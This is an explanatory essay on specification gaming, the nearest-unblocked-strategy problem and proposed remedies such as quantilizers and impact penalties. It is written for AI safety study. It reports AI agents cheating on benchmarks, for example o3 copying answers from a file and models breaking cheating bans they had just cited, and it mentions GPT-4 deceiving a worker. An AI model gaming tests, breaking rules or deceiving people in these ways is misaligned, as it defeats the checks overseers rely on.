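An agent that compares 10,000 plans under nine bans is as likely to turn patients away as one that compares 1,000 plans under none. The bans make this outcome rare when the agent's search is weak, and managers who had watched only such an agent would correctly say that the bans had worked for it. But an agent that examines every plan will adopt the tenth way of turning patients away, which is not banned.

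### The AI that was supposed to make people happy

Arbital's article on the nearest unblocked strategy describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. The programmers are encouraged and give it more computing power.

1. The AI works out that it could give people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI gives someone heroin.
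2. The AI switches to cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the list of illegal ones, and the AI starts thinking about how to invent a new one.
3. The programmers penalize it for forcing any mind-altering drug on anybody. The AI plans to build a separate machine that will do this, and when they cover machines, it plans to pay people to do it.
4. The programmers cover people too. The AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade the public to take heroin voluntarily, and they penalize that.
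5. The AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. It continues to grow more capable, until the programmers can no longer change its goal against its will. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, and look after their twitching bodies.

The penalties seemed to work after the fourth round only because the AI could not yet find a better option that they allowed. New problems appeared each time its options grew. If its options had stopped growing, the programmers might have managed to forbid all the bad solutions.

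The story gives the programmers favorable conditions. They see each plan before the AI carries it out, and the AI lets them edit its goal until the last round. While both conditions hold, the only consequence of a failed ban is that they have to write another. The article accepts that the story might end well if the AI kept checking every new kind of plan with its users, but it advises against relying on this. It recommends restricting an agent to kinds of plan that people have approved, rather than letting it do anything they have not yet forbidden.

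### When one ban is enough

According to the article, people should expect the problem to recur when three conditions hold. The first is that the agent chooses actions for their consequences, or by some similar search, so any action with the same consequence is a candidate. The second is that the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the relevant alternatives. The third is that the designers have no exact statement of what they value in that domain.

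Tic-tac-toe is too simple to meet the richness condition. If designers give a program a large penalty for taking the centre square, they can check the other eight squares and confirm that none has the same effect as the centre. The tokamak was probably closer to this case, since its controller could act only through a fixed set of coils.

Nobody can list every good move in chess, but the rules define checkmate exactly, so programmers don't need an endless series of patches to specify which positions count as wins. A poor chess program could still replace a forbidden mistake with a similar one. For example, if it kept making bad queen moves to the right edge of the board, a ban on those moves might lead it to make bad queen moves to the left edge instead.

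A sensible person in the AI's place would have understood the point of the bans by the second round. Designers could try to give the agent the same understanding by having it learn what the banned solutions have in common. From heroin, cocaine and the invented drug, it might conclude that it should not make people happy by interfering with their brains, a rule that would also cover the final round.

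According to the article, a few examples probably could not teach an agent the concept "low-value". "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated boundary, and the boundary of "low-value" is presumably more complicated. An agent that had fully learned the concept would need only one instruction, to pursue its goal but not in low-value ways.

This objection is somewhat weaker now that language models learn complicated concepts from text and can often explain what a list of prohibitions is for. But more than one rule still fits the examples. The programmers banned only plans they had noticed, so the agent could learn to avoid being noticed. An agent can also understand a rule without giving it any weight in its choices.

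Paul Christiano, commenting on the article, agreed with most of its reasoning but drew a different lesson. He thought that a system which maximizes something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", so reasonable people would not build one. He argued that people who want something they can't define explicitly need a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced agents would be maximizers at all. Christiano hoped to avoid maximization with agents that do what a human overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that such agents would turn out to maximize something too, once somebody worked out the design in detail.

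Christiano seems right that nobody should give a very powerful agent a hand-written goal and a list of exceptions. But people still fix rules one loophole at a time in games and in tests of AI systems, and the results show how well this works.

### Eurisko and the tournament directors

In 1981 a computer program called Eurisko won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University had designed it to discover useful rules of thumb. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of futuristic ships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Most players brought about 20 large ships. After simulating thousands of battles, Eurisko brought 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with small weapons. Most of its opponents surrendered early.

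Many of Eurisko's ideas exploited the exact wording of the rules. In *EURISKO*, Lenat gives the example of crew losses. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Two of its other ideas led the directors to change the rules:

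- Each fleet had to keep some ships away from the battle to carry fuel. Eurisko's fleet used warships for this, and they changed places with damaged ships at the front. The rules allowed the exchange, but players had used it only in desperation. For 1982, the directors made it slower.
- One tiny ship was so agile that no normal enemy could hit it. If the fleet was losing, this ship could hold the front alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would then effectively start again. The directors banned repairs.

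The new rules did not help much. Lenat (1983) reports in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that the changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". In one new loophole, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

Eurisko won again in 1982, even though the directors had announced the final rules only about a week beforehand, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Lenat told Johnson that a week would have been too short in the first year, but that by 1982 Eurisko had rules of thumb general enough to carry over. One was to choose designs that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. Lenat also said the directors threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

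The case is good evidence that closing loopholes one at a time can fail against a strong search, but not that the next solution will resemble the last. Most of the 1981 fleet was slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 fleet was very fast and had no armour. A ship with great offensive power and practically no defence replaced the unhittable ship, which had no weapons. The self-sinking ship did not resemble any forbidden design either, since the rule changes had created the opening for it. The method of searching the rules for extremes stayed the same.

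Nearly all of this account comes from Lenat, who had an interest in the program's reputation. He also reviewed its work about every 12 hours, deleted ideas he thought bad, and gave himself 60% of the credit for the first victory. So a person and a program together did the searching that beat the directors. Lenat wanted to win, so for him nothing had gone wrong. Only the directors found the loopholes unwelcome, because they wanted a contest that resembled naval warfare.

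### Do failures move or become rarer?

Tests of current AI agents can measure how often an agent finds another bad solution after people have blocked some, which Lenat only described. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models long tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, but the ordinary version of the test also left shortcuts open, as many public tests do. One program checked the answers against hidden data, and another searched the record of each run for signs of an exploit.

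Thaman then added four defences, first separately and then together.

| Defence | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in the intermediate files | 5.2% |
| A check on each step of the work | 4.4% |
| Access to fewer files | 4.1% |
| A strict grading program that the agent can't reach | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The four defences together removed 87.7% of the exploits. The share of tasks that the models completed correctly hardly changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after. (In the main comparison, the 13 models' exploit rates average only 4.6%, so the 6.5% presumably covers a different mix of tasks.)

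These figures show little sign that the exploits moved elsewhere. If agents had usually switched to another exploit when one was blocked, each defence would have achieved little alone, and the four separate reductions would add up to less than the combined one. Instead, they add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the combined reduction of 5.7. This reading also fits one of Thaman's examples, in which OpenAI's model o3 had to find certain entries in a large log, a task that takes about eight steps. It took only two steps by finding a file that contained the answers and copying them. When Thaman removed that file, o3 searched the log as intended.

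The result has limits. Thaman treats the rates as minimums because the program that looked for exploits recognized only the kinds Thaman had thought of, and would count a sufficiently new one as honest work. The models also made only one attempt of up to 15 minutes at each task, and nobody trained them against the new defences. Such training would be a much stronger search for exploits, closer to what Eurisko did over thousands of battles. Thaman expects defences to become less effective as models improve, unless test designers keep improving the defences too.

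Another study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), left the shortcuts open and varied the instructions about cheating. It gave 22 models 23 computer-security puzzles under three conditions. The first had no instruction about cheating, the second told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the third listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

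| | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction with threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Tasks passed honestly | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Tasks where a model looked for the answer online | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Tasks where it looked in the test system itself | 15 | 29 | 20 |

(The middle column leaves out one model, whose run was invalid.)

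Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions redirected the tendency to cheat instead of removing it, because seven models searched the test system under the threat but not without an instruction. However, most of the cheating seems to have stopped, since online searches for answers fell by 136 while searches of the test system rose by only five. Searches of the test system rose more in the middle condition, to 29, but 12 of those cases came from Google's two models, one of which had unusually long sessions in that condition. Each model also tried each task only once per condition, and the paper estimates that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks out of 23.

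Once cheating was forbidden, much of the effort seems to have gone into honest work. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65% of the 23 tasks when nobody told it not to, and passed only eight honestly. With a plain instruction not to cheat, it passed 20, all honestly, so it didn't need to cheat to solve most of them.

Both instructions forbade both kinds of search, so most of the remaining cheating broke a stated rule rather than exploiting a gap in its wording, as a nearest unblocked strategy would. In seven cases under the threat, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Better wording, or a better grasp of the rule's purpose, would probably not have stopped those models.

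### Repairing a test before a stronger agent arrives

Removing exploits is more reliable than asking models to ignore them, but someone has to find them first. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, told to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks from five sets of tests, found them in 409. The same task often had several exploits, so fixing one could leave others open.

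One response is to automate the repairs. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one AI system looks for exploits and another repairs the program that grades the work, in a repeated cycle. The cycle cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, a set of tasks that ask for fast code for graphics chips. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which covers many kinds of command-line work, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%.

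The difference fits Arbital's condition about rich domains. KernelBench's tasks resemble one another, so a fix for one can protect many. Terminal Bench's tasks vary much more, and so do the ways to cheat on them. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and other differences between the two sets of tasks could be responsible.

In the happiness story, every penalty held until the AI became more capable. The researchers tested a similar case. They had a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, look for the exploits to repair, and then measured how often stronger models could still cheat. On KernelBench, the rate of successful cheating fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. On Terminal Bench, where the tasks are more varied, it fell from 39% to 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repairs made with a weaker model can therefore hold against a somewhat stronger one, at least in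 a narrow domain like KernelBench.

### Making bad solutions more expensive

The happiness story suggests that a ban is useless unless it covers everything. *Chaining the evil genie* (titotal, 2022) disputes this for the most extreme case, an AI that takes over the world as a step towards its goal. In the usual argument, one person proposes a constraint, another finds a way around it, and after a few rounds they give up. titotal objects that giving up is justified only if the chance of a takeover stays high however many constraints people add. If each constraint lowers that chance, from 99% to 90% to 80% and so on, adding constraints is more like debugging a program, and people should keep going.

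The argument relies on the AI wanting power only as a means to other ends. If a constraint makes the drawbacks of taking over outweigh the benefits, the AI will do something else, even if a loophole still exists in principle.

Thaman's results support the idea that an agent's choice depends partly on how much work the honest route takes compared with the shortcut. The benchmark includes harder versions of its standard tasks, with the same shortcuts but honest solutions that typically take 23 steps instead of 12. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder versions. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0% to 1.8%, although the second increase is small enough to be chance. A ban that works when the honest route is easy may therefore fail when the task gets harder, even if nobody has found a new loophole.

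Whether a constraint discourages the plans it needs to depends on how broad it is. A penalty for giving people heroin does nothing to discourage giving them cocaine. titotal proposes a much broader constraint, under which the AI gains nothing if its actions cause even one death. Overpowering billions of people would be far harder without a single fatal accident, so this constraint affects nearly every route to a takeover. But it requires the AI to judge correctly what counts as causing a death, which titotal admits is tricky to arrange.

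One reader replied that constraints tend to fail together. If a wall of red bricks has a 50% chance of stopping an attacker, adding a wall of blue bricks doesn't reduce the risk to 25%, because whatever gets through one will probably get through the other. People think up all the constraints, so an idea that nobody has had could defeat the whole set. titotal answered that AI designers have an advantage over wall builders because they also build the attacker. Thaman's four defences did complement one another, but they faced agents that were not searching very hard for a way past them.

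Another reader objected that tight constraints would make an AI useless for large, long-term projects. In the tests by Thaman and by Kouremetis and colleagues, bans barely reduced honest performance, but those bans removed only shortcuts that nobody wanted. A ban on plans with far-reaching effects would also remove many of the plans people might want a very capable agent to carry out.

titotal claims only that constraints can prevent a takeover, and warns that an AI could still hurt many people by ordinary means. Overpowering humanity is hard enough that a constraint might put it beyond an agent's ability, but the hospital's agent can keep sick people off its list just by returning their forms.

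## Would limiting the goal, the search or the side effects keep the outcome ordinary?

A ban removes some plans but leaves the agent searching just as hard among the rest. Designers could instead try to remove the agent's incentive to choose extreme plans by giving it a goal it can finish, making it search less hard, or penalizing it for side effects.

### A goal that the agent can finish

MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* is the transcript of a talk by Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He uses an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program with a modest goal, a utility U that is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Extra water doesn't increase U, so the broom seems to have no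 reason to keep pouring once the cauldron is full.

But the broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full. It maximizes expected U, which here equals the probability of a full cauldron. Suppose four buckets bring that probability to 99.9%. The cauldron might still have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If more water and more brooms would raise it to 99.99%, the broom will choose that plan.

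Soares also writes down part of what Mickey values. A flooded workshop counts for −10, a death for −1,000,000, and a funny result for +0.2. So the extra effort gains Mickey 0.0009 of a point, and the flood loses him 10. Capping U limits how much the broom can gain but not the harm it will do for a tiny gain, because U doesn't include that harm.

LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, an article on a forum about rationality and AI, makes the same point with an agent that must paint one car pink. One pink car is enough for full marks. But turning everything within reach into pink cars might make it slightly more likely that at least one car really is pink. If a little more energy always buys a slightly better chance, the agent will use all the energy it can get. (A real program would eventually round such differences off, though perhaps not before the workshop had flooded.)

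Mickey could penalize the broom for its effort. After four buckets it has at most 0.001 left to gain, so a penalty of 0.01 per bucket would make it stop. This works only if the penalty covers every kind of effort. *Edge instantiation* describes a similar rule, under which the agent may move no more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent uses its 50 kilograms to build helpers, which build more helpers and flood the room.

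Giving the agent a goal it can finish doesn't make it easy to stop either. If Mickey switches the broom off halfway, the cauldron probably won't get filled, so the broom has a reason to keep him from doing so.

### Accepting any plan that is good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected score is above a threshold, such as 0.95. The plan with four buckets passes at 0.999, and the agent gains nothing by improving on it. But the plan that floods the workshop passes too. The threshold lets us predict that the cauldron will very probably be full, but not which acceptable plan the agent will use to fill it.

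The choice then depends on how the agent comes up with plans. If it considers them in the order a sensible apprentice would, it will stop at four buckets. But *Edge instantiation* points out that some inner step may rank the plans by another standard, such as how little disk space they use. A program that pours water forever is shorter than one that counts to four and stops, so this step would rank the flood higher. In the hospital example, "refuse all new patients" is likewise one of the shortest plans that meet the target.

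A satisficer could also build a maximizer to do the job. The maximizer would fill the cauldron with a probability well above 0.95, so building one is an acceptable plan and may be an easy one. LessWrong compares this to a person who gets tired of a task and builds an AI to do it.

These arguments show that the threshold doesn't prevent a satisficer from flooding the workshop, though they don't show that flooding is likely. They also show that the safety of the result depends on the process that proposes the plans, which the next proposal makes explicit.

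### Drawing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It chooses a plan as follows:

1. Start from a trusted distribution over plans, γ. For example, γ(a) could be the probability that a competent person would choose plan a.
2. Rank the plans by expected U.
3. Keep only the highest-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of the probability in γ.
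4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to γ.

With q at 1%, the agent picks at random from the top 1% of plans. With q at 100%, it imitates γ. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the plans that γ includes.

The benefit is a limit on harm, which takes only a few lines to prove. Let P(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan a. The kept plans had a total probability of q, and dividing by q makes their probabilities add up to 1. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

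P(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, where c is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under γ. If c is 1 for a disaster and 0 for everything else, the same limit applies to the probability of the disaster.

Suppose γ gives each of the hospital's 100,000 plans the same probability. Then a plan drawn from γ has a 0.01% chance of turning patients away, and a plan chosen by a quantilizer with q at 1% has at most a 1% chance of doing so.

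| q | Plans it draws from | Chance of meeting the target | Chance of turning patients away | Chance that it is harmless, given that it meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 2% | 0.01% | 95% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 20% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 94.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100% | 10% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

(The last column again assumes that the plans with familiar harms have the same spread of scores as the harmless ones.)

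The chance of turning patients away reaches the limit in every row because the worst plans score highest. If those plans were scattered among the other successful plans, the chance would be lower at small values of q.

Taking the best of 100 random plans carried the same 1% risk but met the target only 87% of the time, and the risk grew with a faster computer. A quantilizer with q set to 1% could draw 10,000 plans, keep the best 100 and pick one at random. On a faster computer it could draw 10 million and keep the best 100,000, and the risk would still be 1%.

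Taylor also proved that no rule achieves a higher expected U under the same limit. A rule that made some plan more than 1/q times as likely as γ does would break the limit for a harm that only that plan causes. Every plan therefore has a maximum probability, and a quantilizer gets the most expected U by giving the highest-scoring plans their maximum until the probabilities add up to 1.

An observer who knows γ and q can predict more about a quantilizer than whether it will succeed. If people would do something once in a million times, a quantilizer with q at 1% will do it at most once in 10,000 times. It will never adopt a plan that has zero probability under γ. These limits apply to every plan, so the observer doesn't need a list of the harmful ones.

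This largely fixes the weak step in inferring a good outcome from a met goal, because a quantilizer chooses among the kinds of plan that people have seen. If q equals the share of plans under γ that succeed, which is 2% in the hospital, the agent in effect picks one of γ's successful plans at random, so it has the same 5% chance of doing harm as those plans do.

Cross and colleagues recommend limits of this kind. In their railway example, a maximizer with the faulty goal would cause a crash every time. If human signallers would cause a crash one time in a million, a quantilizer based on them, with q at 1%, would cause one at most one time in 10,000. But a quantilizer based on a random choice among the four switch settings, with q at 25%, would crash the trains every time.

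The KL penalty that developers use when training language models is similar, but it limits only an average over all answers, while a quantilizer limits the increase for each answer separately. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that some methods that maximize a weighted sum of U and a bonus for imitating people can lose any amount of V.

The same idea can protect an agent from false reward readings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that visits every state once and then settles in one picked at random from those with high observed rewards. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and one state in 100 gives a false reading. The paper's formula then sets the cut-off for a high reward at 0.9. If at least a tenth of all states appear to meet it, at most a tenth of those have false readings, so the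 agent can expect a true reward of at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. An agent that maximizes observed reward might settle in a state with a false reading of 1 and get no true reward.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The limit applies to each choice separately, so a series of choices can still produce an extraordinary outcome. Suppose that under ordinary practice the hospital postpones a certain patient's appointment in one month out of ten, independently each month. If postponing it scores in the top 10% every month, a quantilizer with q at 10% that chooses afresh each month would postpone it every time. Each choice is within the limit, but after a year the patient has been postponed twelve times in a row, which has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening under ordinary practice.

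If the harms of separate choices add up, the total stays within 1/q times its usual level. That limit may not hold when the harm depends on the combination of choices. The agent could restore it by choosing one plan for the whole year, but it would then get one top-10% choice a year instead of twelve, and the hospital would need a trusted distribution over year-long plans. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

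Even for one choice, keeping the chance of a disaster below 1% when q is 1% requires its chance under γ to be below 0.01%. To be 95% confident of that from observation, people would need to see about 30,000 choices under γ without a disaster. A γ that gives every possible outcome the same chance offers no protection when most outcomes are bad. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies its general argument about power-seeking to a set of decision rules that includes a quantilizer of this kind.

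The limit also applies to success. If people would find a cure for some disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q at 1% would find one at most once in 10,000 attempts. Lowering q to one in a million could make success certain, but it could also make certain any disaster that is equally rare under γ. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for tasks that people sometimes do well and that are usually harmless when done well, and much less useful for tasks that nobody has done.

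A satisficer might hand its job to a maximizer, but this is less of a danger with a quantilizer. MIRI's summary argues that a quantilizer will avoid such a plan if the plan is very unlikely under γ, the distribution from which it draws its actions. That argument was stronger in 2015. People now give tasks to AI agents every day, so a γ based on how people work today might include the plan quite often.

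Carey also examines the assumption that U never understates V. If this holds and U overstates V by k on average under γ, the quantilizer's expected V is at least its expected U minus k/q. If U can also understate V, by up to c, the possible loss grows by (1 − q)c/q, which is 99 points when c is 1 point and q is 1%. For example, U might undervalue 99 ordinary plans by a point each and overvalue the plan it ranks highest by 99 points. The errors then average zero under γ, but the quantilizer picks the overvalued plan.

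If U can understate V without limit but overstate it only by a limited amount, either imitation or maximizing has the best guarantee. If it can do both without limit, only imitation has a guarantee. Many ordinary actions could also have large effects that nobody can foresee. The good and bad effects might roughly cancel out when people act, but a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. The quantilizer's guarantee is more convincing for a self-contained task than for running a company.

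Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using recordings of human play as γ:

- In *Mountain Car*, U was how far right the car was. An agent trained to maximize it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.
- In *Hopper*, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but U was how far it leaned forward. The maximizer leaned over and fell.
- In *Video Pinball*, U was the game's score. The maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely, and V subtracted points for this.

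Quantilizers did better than maximizers in all three games. In *Hopper*, the version with q at 1% was also clearly better than plain imitation, but in the other two games quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for *Video Pinball*, which wasn't the game where they did best. One likely reason is that Carey had only 380 recorded games of pinball, so the top 1% was about four games, which is very little to learn from.

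LessWrong's *Quantilization* therefore describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But for a single decision with a well-understood γ, the arithmetic is simple and the limit holds.

### Charging the agent for what it changes

Another approach is to leave the search unchanged and subtract from U a penalty for the agent's effect on the world. The penalty needs a way to measure change and a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare with.

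Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. It measures how much harder the agent has made it to get to other states. Let R(s, x) be 1 if the agent is already in state x and smaller the more steps it needs to get there from s, falling to 0 if it can't get there at all. If b is the baseline state and s is the actual one, the penalty is the average over all states x of

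max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

The penalty for moving a chair is small because the agent can move it back. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase permanently unreachable, so if those are half of all states, the penalty is about a half.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation* in 2019. Instead of states, it uses a set of n auxiliary goals that the agent isn't trying to achieve. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. One version of the agent's score for an action is

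U(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The bars mean that gains in ability cost as much as losses. An agent that collects tools and money becomes better at almost any goal, so this formula discourages it from gaining power as well as from breaking things.

Suppose the broom's three auxiliary goals are keeping the floor dry, sweeping the workshop and collecting buckets. The fictional numbers below show how well the broom could do on each.

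| Action | Dry floor | Sweeping | Buckets | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Carry one bucket of water | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Make ten more brooms | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Flood the workshop | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With λ at 1, carrying four buckets incurs a penalty of 0.04 and raises expected U to 0.999, a gain that far outweighs the penalty. Making more brooms would then add a penalty of 0.23 and raise expected U by less than 0.001, so the broom stops. An observer could predict that the cauldron would be full and that the broom would still be about as able as before to do the other three things.

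The auxiliary goals don't have to include what people value. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on John Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With just one randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects. SafeLife was much larger than the grids of earlier tests, but an agent with access to the internet would have to estimate how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal in a far more complicated world.

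The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. If Mickey's apprentice came in to cook dinner, the broom might stop him so that the ingredients stayed as they were.

The baseline could instead be the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated a problem with this baseline using a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off before it falls and breaks. But the vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a change. The agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, a behavior called *offsetting*. A medical agent with the same baseline could have a reason to cure a patient and then let the patient die.

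The formula with ∅ removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it whole. But the agent also loses its reason to repair its own damage. Suppose it opens a door on its way out, and the wind could then blow a vase over. Closing the door would lead to a different outcome from doing nothing, so it may add to the penalty. People want the agent to undo some of its effects and leave others alone, and a fixed baseline doesn't distinguish between the two.

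Some serious harms change very little that can be measured. When GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment, it changed one person's beliefs. An agent could keep a sick patient off a waiting list by altering one word on a form. Attainable utility preservation measures the agent's ability to achieve other goals, which may be the same whether or not that patient sees a doctor. Curing a common disease would change a great many things, so a heavy penalty on change would discourage it.

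The penalty also gives the agent something new to optimize. LessWrong's article on mild optimization warns that a low-impact agent would try as hard as it could to reduce its measured impact to zero, which might itself lead to strange behaviour. A subtle flaw in the measure could then matter as much as a flaw in U. For example, if the formula tracks only what the agent itself could do, the agent might build a helper and make its own abilities look unchanged.

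The article recommends using all three limits together. A small goal leaves the agent little to gain from extreme plans, an impact penalty gives it a reason to avoid them, and a mild search is less likely to find loopholes in the penalty. Such an agent might "just paint the damn car pink and then stop". The combination seems sensible, but the article considers mild optimization unsolved, mainly because nobody knows how to stop a mild agent from building a stronger one.

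### Dirt under the rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) tested a penalty on a simulated cleaning robot. The robot moved around a grid of 25 squares, four with dirt and another with a bin. It could vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one load at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. U was the number of squares that a cheap sensor registered as clean, with a maximum of 24 because the bin's square never counted. V was the number of loads that reached the bin.

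Osei first compared two hand-written programs on 20 random layouts. The program that covered all the dirt averaged 24.0 on U and 0 on V, while the one that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on U and 3.6 on V. Someone who saw only the U scores could not have told the programs apart.

Osei then trained two robots on one fixed layout. The second robot lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying a load when its 40 steps ran out. Covering dirt to fake a clean square earned only 1 point, so doing it now lowered the robot's score.

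| | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Squares that looked clean (U) | 23 | 23 |
| Loads delivered, out of four (V) | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's real performance fell back towards that of the first robot. This suggests that the penalty was not enough without the demonstrations.

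Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper states that the second robot never abandoned a load, but its accounts show a cost of 1 for that robot. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended with an undelivered load. For the first robot, the accounts show a gain of 2 clean-looking squares. The grid starts with 20, so the total should be 22, not the reported 23.

The most useful result is that, in this world, the gain in clean-looking squares always equals the number of loads delivered plus the number of coverings and abandoned loads. A supervisor who could count these fakes could therefore work out how much real cleaning had happened by subtracting them from the gain, without looking in the bin. If the designers capped the number of fakes at K, real deliveries would fall short of the visible gain by at most K.

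The equation holds because Osei's penalty lists every way to fake a clean square, which is possible in such a small world. That makes it closer to a complete set of bans than to a general penalty on side effects. Relative reachability, which is a general penalty, would penalize the robot about as much for cleaning a square as for hiding the dirt, because the robot can't lift a rug once it is down or take dirt back out of the bin. To penalize only the hiding, it would have to reflect that people want the dirt in the bin.

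## When does meeting the goal predict a good outcome?

In the tiny world of Osei's cleaning robot, a supervisor could work out V from U. More generally, meeting the goal is good evidence of a good outcome if high U goes with high V among all the outcomes the agent can reach. This would be true if the goal covered everything that matters in its domain, or if the agent pursued what people meant instead of what they wrote. The danger would also be smaller if the agent didn't search hard for U. People might trust the agent because it had behaved well so far.

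### Goals that cover their whole domain

Deep Blue's goal was complete in this sense, since winning was all that anyone wanted from it. The goal of proving a theorem is nearly complete in the same way. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the checker is sound, any proof it accepts shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter how strange the proof is or how an AI found it, so a stronger search does no harm.

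But somebody has to write the formal statement, and it may differ from the theorem they had in mind. Suppose a mathematician wants an AI to find three fourth powers that add to another fourth power. Euler guessed in the eighteenth century that no positive whole numbers would do this, and nobody found any until 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. If the mathematician forgets to require positive numbers, the AI can submit 0⁴ + 0⁴ + 0⁴ = 0⁴, and the proof assistant will accept it. Similarly, if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other by mistake, any conclusion follows from them, and the AI can prove the theorem without any interesting mathematics.

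The formal statement is therefore a proxy, though an unusually good one. It may be only a few lines, so a mathematician can check it carefully even if the proof is thousands of lines long.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected score can never lower expected V. They show that a proxy that includes only the most important things usually fails this test. Suppose a robot's owner values a clean kitchen at 3 points and a clean bedroom and bathroom at 2 points each (V), but the robot's goal counts only the kitchen (U). If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and bathroom to cleaning the kitchen, U rises from 0 to 3 and V falls from 4 to 3.

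The test is stricter than predicting a good outcome requires, because it covers every possible change in the robot's behaviour. For example, if the robot would otherwise have cleaned nothing, the owner gains from a clean kitchen even though the goal fails the test.

### Understanding what people meant and acting on it

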